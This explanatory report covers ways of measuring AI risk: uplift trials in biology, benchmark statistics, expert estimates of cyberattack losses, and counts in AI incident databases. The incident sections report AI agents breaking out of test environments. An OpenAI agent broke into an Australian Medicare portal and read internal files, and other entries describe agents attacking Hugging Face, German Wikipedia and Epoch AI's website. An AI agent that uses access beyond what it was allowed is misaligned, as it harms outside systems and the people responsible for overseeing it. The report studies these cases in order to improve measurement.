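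Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks that developers submit to a trial and 50% on the tasks they withhold. If they withhold one task in five, and all tasks are equally long, the true saving is 14%, but the trial would measure 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, provides some evidence that developers can recognise such tasks. It estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole trial and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go substantially faster with AI. The speedup may have been even larger on the withheld tasks.

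This problem gets worse as AI improves, because more people refuse to work without it. One solution METR is considering is to assign everyone a fixed task. That would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the result would depend, as with a benchmark, on how well the researchers' tasks represent ordinary work.

### Which questions still separate the models

An overall benchmark score gives every question the same weight, although a question that all models answer correctly can't help to compare them. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version,

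P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination*, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the question's difficulty. Researchers record which models answered which questions correctly, then use a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable.

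Suppose an old model has an ability of 2, a new one has an ability of 3, and every question has a discrimination of 1.5. On an easy question, with a difficulty of 0, the chance of success rises from 95% to 99%. On a hard one, with a difficulty of 2.5, it rises from 32% to 68%, so the new model is more than twice as likely to solve it. If the benchmark has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, the overall score rises from 83% to 93%, which could look like the last small improvement on a nearly solved benchmark.

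In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, written for the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method to tests of biological knowledge and skill that could be used for both medicine and weapons. They found that many tasks no longer provide information about the leading models. Other tasks still separate them, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks. An analyst who tracked only the average score could therefore underestimate how much had changed.

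Separate evidence is still needed to connect those difficult tasks to real-world risk. Item response theory can identify a question that separates a stronger model from a weaker one, but it can't establish that the stronger model would be more useful to someone making a weapon. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models have rapidly saturated all the publicly described biology benchmarks, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill, but the tests leave out so many real-world complications that it is hard to know what this implies.

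The simple formula also assumes that one ability explains all the answers. A model that solves hard genetics problems but fails easy ones about laboratory equipment doesn't fit this assumption well. Researchers can add a second ability to the formula, but they then need more models to estimate it, and models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes.

### How to test a link

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to use one measurement to predict another.

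1. State which models the link is supposed to cover, and whether the decision depends on their order or on the level of the target. METR's maintainer study shows that a score can be far too high even when it might still be useful for comparing models.
2. Fix the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the tools before looking at the results. If experts disagree about the rule, calculate the score both ways. Check for irrelevant obstacles as well. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, give the example of a model that looks incapable because it can't produce the answer format that the test requires. A control test of the format alone would reveal this.
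3. Choose the proxy using older models and test it on later ones. A random division is too easy, because it puts close relatives from the same family on both sides, and because an indicator has to work on models that don't exist yet.
4. Compare models released at about the same time. Then check whether the proxy predicts the target better than the release date or an index of general capability does. If it doesn't, the cheaper measure will do.
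5. Report an interval for the correlation, and the typical error of the predictions for the later models.

The last step is less common than it should be. Bean and colleagues led a review of more than 400 benchmarks and found that surprisingly few use statistics to draw conclusions. For a correlation *r* across *n* models, an approximate 95% interval comes from converting *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

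then adding and subtracting 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3), and converting both results back. A rank correlation of 0.81 across 18 models, for example, has an interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.93 on a single test. Patel and colleagues give their average as 0.81 ± 0.04, but the 0.04 describes how much the result varied when they used different samples of the same 18 models to choose the proxy. It does not cover the chance that another 18 models would have given a different answer.

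In an invented example, scores on a cheap hacking test have a correlation of 0.9 with success on real networks across 24 models released over three years. The analyst chose the test using the 16 oldest models. Among the 8 newest, all released within a few months, the correlation is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.89. The test might predict the newest models' success very well or not at all. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, the analyst would need 16 models released around the same time before the interval excluded zero. Testing each of the 8 models twice with different tools would produce 16 results, but counting them as 16 separate models would make the interval too narrow.

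## Checking whether capability predicts harm

Researchers can run a cheap test on 16 models and compare the results with success on real networks, but they can't do the same for uplift because every measurement requires a trial with people. For most of the links after uplift, they have only expert judgement.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on uplift in biology comes from the Active Site trial, which SecureBio considers the only one large enough so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked four hours a day in a real laboratory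 in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The work imitated *reverse genetics* (making a virus from its known genetic sequence) but used a harmless virus. The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Two other tasks tested supporting skills, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

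The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. The companies' safety filters were turned off.

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

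The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding in the AI group and 55.3% in the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This comparison is less reliable because excluding dropouts can make randomly assigned groups unlike each other.

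Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked for a more sensitive measure after seeing the results. They combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Using the same model, they estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for every step of an attack.

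They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the group where more people start a task will tend to be ahead at every later step of it.

### Why high scores helped novices so little

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including a virology test and a set of DNA assembly problems. Leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Anyone who treated those scores as a measure of uplift would have expected the AI group to do much better than the internet group.

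The mismatch was clearest in assembling DNA, the only task on which the AI group succeeded less often. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups asked for the right materials about equally often.

One explanation is that the benchmarks measure what a model can tell an expert. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask again, while a novice may not know what to ask. Part of the difficulty was also that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to explain in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

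Participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But participants who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

Asking people whether AI helps would also have been misleading. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

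In the ransomware chain, the link from ability to uplift had an assumed correlation of 0.5. The trial suggests that this link depends on the user as well as the model. The same model, with the same benchmark score, might help a trained biologist much more than it helps a novice, or much less if the biologist already knows the answers.

### What the trial can rule out

A trial with no significant result can still rule out a large effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend choosing in advance the smallest uplift that would be worrying, then testing whether the true uplift is below it. They define uplift as a ratio:

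*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

They give a fivefold uplift as an example of a worrying level. The confidence interval for the core sequence lies entirely below 5 but includes 2, so the trial is good evidence that these models did not give these novices a fivefold uplift, but not good evidence against a doubling.

The trial was too small to settle whether success had doubled. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a chance of at least 95%. A trial would need roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as this one had, to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

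The ratio can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made a new group of people dangerous, which deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, an infinite *U* may be due to luck. If 2% of people can do the task without AI, a comparison group of 20 will have no successes about two times out of three.

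The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. These omissions could hide uplift if AI is good at planning and purchasing. They could also make the whole attack look easier than it is.

We also can't infer much from the results about newer models or better tools. Hong and colleagues mention AI systems built for biology that make fewer mistakes in sequence analysis, which is where their participants struggled. They warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. According to SecureBio, Active Site plans further trials that cover other kinds of attacker and address weaknesses in the method.

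### From one trial to a link

Even a much larger trial of this kind would not show whether benchmark scores correlate with uplift. Participants could switch freely among the models, so the trial gives one uplift figure for access to all of them, not a separate figure for each model.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose running trials on several generations of models and then fitting a formula such as

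*U* ≈ *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + …

Here each *B* is a benchmark score and each *β* is how much the predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one point. Developers would run new trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift is worrying.

Fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores would need many large trials, as would SecureBio's plan to check benchmarks against trials. With three benchmarks and three trials, the formula can nearly always match the trial results exactly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift.

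Trials also use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones, which adds another link to the chain. Vaccaro and colleagues would require performance on the safe task to predict performance on similar tasks with an *R*² above 0.25 in new data. This *R*² is the same measure as predictive skill, so a safe task could pass even if predictions from it reduce the typical error by only 13%. The dangerous task may be less similar to the safe task than any of the tasks used in this check, and nobody can safely test the prediction on the dangerous task.

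### Asking experts what a score means

Without a series of trials, analysts ask experts to estimate how capability relates to harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Each task's difficulty can be measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

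In their scenario, criminals send deceptive emails to employees of a large American company, get into its systems, install malicious software and steal data or money. The experts estimated only one step of this attack, creating and installing the software. Murray and colleagues told them that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then showed the experts five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

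The experts had 15 minutes per task. They spent half of that time reading and making a first estimate, then discussed their answers for five minutes and revised them. Seven people completed all the questions, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The estimated chance of success rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that had saturated Cybench. If nothing else in the attack changed, expected losses would rise by 20% to 40% in the first case and by 60% to 160% in the second.

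These figures describe what a few people believed after a short discussion. Nobody observed criminals with and without the models. The experts also had to extrapolate a long way, from solving a competition puzzle to building software that works on a company's real network, and they disagreed widely about how far a model could go. A better benchmark would reduce the extrapolation, but experts would still have to do some.

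The question also assumed that the criminals had full access to the model. Suppose a model raises a gang's chance of success to 60%, but safeguards keep half of the gangs from using it. If those gangs still succeed 25% of the time, the average is 42.5%. The benchmark score doesn't measure what share of gangs the safeguards block.

### From estimates to a range of losses

The fifth step of SaferAI's six-step procedure is a more careful version of this exercise. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each part of the attack at about five levels of AI ability. They define the hardest task a model can solve as the hardest one on which it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. For each level, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the range before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

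The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement, so the researchers keep any differences that remain. Completing one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers skip any step at which attackers already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI.

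In the sixth step, a computer turns these answers into a range of possible losses. It first fits a curve to each expert's estimate of each quantity. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the average of the curve is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the ends of the curve. An expert might think 240 gangs most likely, with a curve that runs from 200 to 400. The average is then 260, because the number has more room to be surprisingly high than surprisingly low.

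The computer then runs a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the loss. The results show how often the loss exceeds any given amount.

It matters that all the values in one run come from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects 400 gangs to succeed in 5% of their attempts, and another expects 100 gangs to succeed in 20%. With 10 attempts per gang, both predict 200 successful attacks. A run that combined the first expert's number of gangs with the second expert's success rate would predict 800, which neither expert believes.

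The simulation can't correct mistakes that the experts share. Murray and colleagues also point out two simplifications. Their model ignores the fact that a higher chance of success would probably attract more gangs. And the experts estimate averages, so the final range reflects uncertainty about the average but not the variation between attacks. If a few attacks cause most of the damage, the method will probably underestimate the risk.

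### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues applied the procedure to their nine cybercrime scenarios. In seven, estimated losses were higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The estimates rose significantly again for a model that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks they used, Cybench and BountyBench. All four quantities in the calculation contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers.

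Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, Murray and colleagues had a language model play several cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans', but predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of gangs, and a lower total risk. The simulated experts were also less uncertain, especially about very capable models.

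That greater certainty is little evidence of accuracy. Characters played by one language model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their answers can agree closely and still be wrong. Their agreement with the humans is only slightly better evidence, because nobody knows how accurate the humans are.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and more about difficult benchmark tasks than about easy ones. In the extortion example, most of the increase in losses came from two such quantities, the number of gangs and the number of attempts they made. Expert judgement therefore seems to be weakest on these quantities, where no test of a model can replace it, and on the most capable models, which matter most.

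Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify which estimate they dispute, which is harder when a risk is described only as "significant". Exact predictions can also be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly records show no change, its authors need to revise it.

### How well experts predicted the laboratory trial

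The Active Site trial allowed a rare comparison of expert forecasts of uplift with a measured result. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, but 6.6% and 5.2% did.

Whether this refutes the forecast depends on how one measures uplift. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval for that ratio, whose upper bound is 2.62. But they also expected a gain of 15 percentage points, and the trial's results are only compatible with changes between a loss of about 10 points and a gain of about 7. A forecaster who gets the ratio right can still be badly wrong about the number of dangerous people by overestimating how many people will succeed at all.

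Hong and colleagues misjudged the difficulty of tasks in both directions. They had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a teacher, but over half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than the researchers had expected. Experts who estimate an attack step by step could make the same kind of mistake at every step.

Forecasts of epidemics also depend on such judgements, and there is even less evidence to test them against. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti and Halstead, who start from hypothetical results of benchmarks and uplift trials. In one example, they suppose that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

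The effect of a 10-point gain depends heavily on how many people could already do the task. A rise from 1% to 11% multiplies the number of capable people by 11, while a rise from 20% to 30% multiplies it by only 1.5. Mid-2025 models do not seem to have produced a 10-point gain, since one that large lies outside the range that fits the Active Site results, and the tasks in that trial were simpler than making influenza. If a later trial did find such a gain, someone would still have to judge how many of the capable people would want to cause an epidemic and whether the virus would spread.

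### From refusals to exposure

For more common harms, analysts can replace some of this judgement with records of how people use AI. Few benchmarks make the attempt. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.Yu and colleagues propose to adjust refusal rates by how often people make each kind of request:

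frequency of exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from a benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Exposures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
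| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The last two rows follow the full results in the appendix of Yu and colleagues. A summary table in their main text swaps both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories, which wrongly makes violence the most common exposure. Multiplying the figures in that table gives 1,500 for violence and 9,000 for sexual content, so sexual content is the most common exposure under either set of figures.

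The model's failure rate varies about ninefold across the four categories, but the estimated exposure varies a thousandfold. A developer who wants to reduce the number of unwanted answers would therefore start with sexual content. But the formula counts exposures without weighting them by severity, so this would be the wrong choice if one answer about self-harm does far more damage than one about sex.

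The formula also treats each request separately, which makes it a poor guide to determined attackers. A person who asks about self-harm once has a 2.2% chance of getting an answer. If each rewording had the same independent chance, a person who tried ten rewordings would get an answer at least once about 20% of the time. Such attackers are also so rare that a million ordinary conversations may contain none.

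### When exposure measures popularity

Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises, then multiplied the shortcomings they found by estimates of severity and use. For conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, they calculated that the "potential-harm burden" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

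Most of this difference is due to popularity. Their estimates give OpenAI's platform a 59% share and Anthropic's 3%, or about 46,200 such conversations a month against 2,300. Both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for the Anthropic model, so the average conversation was worse with the Anthropic model. A public health agency might care most about the total, but a parent choosing between the two would need the figure per conversation.

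Yu and colleagues also list 14,000 conversations a month for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but their formula gives about 7,800 for a 10% share.

### The weakest numbers in a liability estimate

Yu and colleagues also estimate the harm in dollars, calculating that a medium-sized platform might owe roughly $14,000 a year for copyright violations. Only the first factor in this estimate, the 0.6% failure rate, comes from a benchmark. They had no direct figure for the share of requests that are hostile and about copyright, so they used the share of WildChat conversations that contain a known trick for bypassing safeguards, 9,845 out of about 1.04 million, and treated all of these as concerning copyright. If only one in twenty did, the estimate would fall to about $700.

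By Yu and colleagues' figures, the platform would produce about 220 infringing answers a year. To estimate how many lead to a claim, they divided the 3,944 copyright lawsuits filed in American federal courts in one year by roughly two million takedown notices. Applied to the 220 answers, that rate gives about one claim every two years. But most of those notices had nothing to do with AI, and copyright owners can't send a notice about a chatbot's answer they never see.

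The calculation also uses a typical award where it needs the average award. Yu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of past awards, which gives $31,591, and they put most awards between $345 and $2.9 million. A few huge awards raise the ordinary average far above this typical figure. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is about $405,000, and the expected liability is nearly $180,000 a year. This correction multiplies the estimate by about 13, while halving the model's failure rate on the benchmark would only halve it.

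## Using incident counts as a measure of harm

Counting harm directly would remove much of this guesswork. Several organisations count AI incidents, but they can count only those that somebody has recorded. Their counts are therefore proxies too, even though they come from the very end of the chain.

### From an event to a record

An event enters an incident database only if somebody notices it, attributes it to AI and publishes an account that the database then picks up. A firm that pays a ransomware gang, for example, may prefer to keep quiet about it. In symbols,

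records = events × P(noticed) × P(attributed, if noticed) × P(published, if attributed) × P(entered, if published)

The *recorded share* is the product of the four probabilities. If 1,000 harmful events happen every year and the recorded share rises from 5% to 15%, the number of records added each year triples from 50 to 150, although harm hasn't changed. The table uses invented numbers to show how easily this could happen.

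| Step | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 50% | 60% |
| Attributed to AI | 40% | 60% |
| Published | 50% | 70% |
| Entered | 50% | 60% |
| Recorded share | 5% | 15% |

Each step improves by at most half, but the improvements multiply. The share of incidents recorded can also fall. If journalists lose interest in a type of scam once it becomes common, the number of victims could double while the incident count stays flat.

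Some records may not describe AI incidents at all. Titles in the AI Incident Database often include words like "reportedly" and "purportedly" because nobody has confirmed what the AI did, or whether AI was involved. Even a well-documented case can be hard to attribute to a developer. In an entry added to the database in November 2026, Epoch AI reports that AI agents attacked its website during another firm's safety tests. Epoch AI names no model or developer because it hasn't verified which were involved, so a count of incidents by developer would miss this one.

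### Two ways to collect cases

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. These numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to search the news, group articles about the same event and label the result. It then listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many.

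A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. Of the monitor's 16 newest entries, six were hazards, including a prediction that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Using the total as a number of harms therefore counts forecasts and lobbying as harms.

The AI Incident Database is more selective, but its growth also depends on how its editors work. The table shows how many incident numbers it added in each period.

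| Period | New numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | About 60 |

The monthly pace of new entries rose by about three quarters in a year. At least 15 of the 148 entries added in May–July came from Kosovo, and the whole batch was only 39 larger than the one before. Atherton (2026) had searched the local press and worked backwards after reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a summary of the additions, he warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. His search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but it doesn't show that Kosovo has an unusual number of fake videos.

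The same batch included a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland and a 2023 failure of earthquake warnings in Turkey. Because editors keep adding old events, the count for the most recent year is always lower than it will be later. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that even the figures for past years keep changing. A fairer comparison would allow the same amount of time for entering each year's events, for example by comparing the 2025 events entered by the end of 2025 with the 2026 events entered by the end of 2026.

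Entries also vary enormously in size. A Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims counts as one entry, and so does each of two Florida scams in which someone used fake pictures of a missing dog to demand money for a vet.

Rating the severity of incidents would help, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker does so for ten types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. It uses only the order of the ratings, such as minor, moderate and severe, because exact severity scores are often missing or inconsistent. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) notes that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently.

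MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't independent evidence of a trend. Language models sort the reports, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares eight models with expert reviewers. More consistent sorting would make the categories more reliable, but it can't add incidents that nobody reported.

The overlap between two independent lists can be used to estimate how many incidents both miss. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The second list contains 20% of the incidents on the first, so it probably contains about 20% of all incidents, which suggests a total of 400. For AI incidents this estimate would be too low, because both databases depend heavily on the news, so they tend to include the same incidents and miss those that never become public.

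### How long a record can take

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Most of the dates below, in Australian time, come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The date of the report to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

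| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
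| 15 September | The agency reports the breach to the Signals Directorate | 88 |

At the end of August, a count of such breaches of Australian government sites would have shown none for June. The agency learned of the breach only from OpenAI, which had found it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The count might still be zero if OpenAI had not looked for breaches or had not reported this one.

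The dates in a database can add a further error. The breach happened in June, but the OECD's monitor has an entry for it dated 10 November, when the news was that Australia would create an AI regulator. A monthly chart based on those dates would count the breach in November.

A developer may also notice a warning without acting on it. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The American congressman Greg Casar wrote in a letter to OpenAI about the attack that agents had first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but evaluations continued each time.

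Visible accidents become public much sooner. On 9 November, a self-driving bus carrying passengers hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka. No one was hurt, and the city announced the crash the same day. The crash was in the AI Incident Database within a week, whereas news of the Medicare breach took almost three months to reach the agency concerned. Comparing the two types of incident in the latest month's records would therefore make hidden intrusions look rarer than they are.

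### Rules that would change the count

Developers currently have wide discretion over what to report. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes an earlier escape by OpenAI's agents that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany and went unreported. In September, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting such attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify and would welcome a duty to report, according to the Czech news report *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* (ČT24).

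On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to put mandatory safety requirements in a bill next year. A new regulator could then penalise companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI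 crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

If the reporting law works, recorded incidents will rise sharply in its first year, and critics may take this as proof that AI has become more dangerous or that the law has failed. To prevent this misreading, statisticians could keep a separate count of the incidents that would have become public without the law. Reports would be most useful for measurement if they included the dates the incident occurred and was discovered, its severity, and how many times the developer had run similar systems without trouble.

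### A forecast of records

A statistical forecast from January 2026 projects that the number of incidents recorded each year could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. It uses entries in the AI Incident Database from the 1990s to 2025, adjusted for the incomplete final year. The model is a *Poisson regression*, a standard method for counts, in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant percentage each year, with a different rate from 2021, when records began to rise faster. It gives recent years more weight and uses a Monte Carlo simulation to produce a range.

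The forecast 6- to 11-fold rise over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that recorded incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Five more years at that rate would give a 7.6-fold rise, so the forecast mostly continues the recent trend.

To test the method, the forecasters used data from before 2022 to predict the next three years. Their baseline assumed that the recent average would continue. Such a baseline is easy to beat when a series is growing quickly, but the model didn't beat it every year, though it did much better in 2024. The forecasters used the errors from this test to set the width of their forecast range, so the test can't show whether that width is right.

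Poisson regression also assumes that incidents occur independently, but one editor's decision to search the Kosovo press produced at least 15 entries. The forecasters note that a single person compiled half of the reports in the database. If that person took a year off, the count could fall without any change in AI.

The forecasters state that they are predicting recorded incidents. An eightfold rise could mean eight times as many harmful events, or twice as many with four times the share recorded, and the database can't show which. The forecasters suggest using media coverage to estimate how the recorded share has changed. Until someone does this, the forecast is more useful for deciding how many people a regulator needs to process reports than for estimating future harm.

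### Dividing by use

Even a complete count of harmful events would not show whether a system had become safer, because people might be using it more. Suppose a chatbot causes 200 incidents in 100 million conversations one year and 400 incidents in 400 million conversations the next. Harm has doubled, but the risk per conversation has fallen from 2 in a million to 1 in a million.

The denominator of an incident rate should measure opportunities for the harm to occur. Miles driven work well for cars. For agents that might break into other people's computers, the number of runs with internet access is better than the number of customers, because one customer may start thousands of runs. For voice-cloning scams, the number of people who use AI is a poor choice, since a few gangs can call millions of people who don't use it.

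The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share adjusts for growing attention to AI, but not for how much people use it. If news about AI incidents rose by 50% while all AI news doubled because of stories about investment, the share would fall by a quarter, even if incidents per user had risen.

### What zero incidents shows

A count of zero still limits how large the risk can be, provided that the number of trials is known. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce no incidents at least 5% of the time is the solution of

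(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, this gives an upper bound of *p* ≈ 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without an incident, the upper bound is 1%.

How reassuring a count of zero incidents is depends on how much people will use the system. If a developer reviews a million agent runs and finds no break-ins, the 95% upper bound on the break-in rate is 3 in a million, so a billion further runs could still produce 3,000 break-ins. If the review would catch only one break-in in ten, the bound is ten times higher. In general, if a review of *n* runs has a chance *d* of detecting each incident, the bound is about 3/(*nd*).

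The trials also have to be independent and resemble future use. A thousand runs of the same task may provide little more information than one, because the obstacles are the same each time. For catastrophes, there are very few trials. Ten years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 26% on the annual probability, and even that assumes the risk stayed constant, which is implausible when developers release more capable models every few months.

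### Automated driving

Self-driving cars are easier to assess than most AI systems because companies can log every mile and crashes leave physical evidence. The usual proxies are crashes, near-collisions and *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the software. The following table compares two **invented** fleets. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, assuming events occur independently.

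| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
| Disengagements per million miles | 200 | 50 |
| Near-collisions per million miles | 50 (46–55) | 80 (68–93) |
| Injury crashes | 8 | 4 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.8 (0.35–1.6) | 2.0 (0.5–5.1) |

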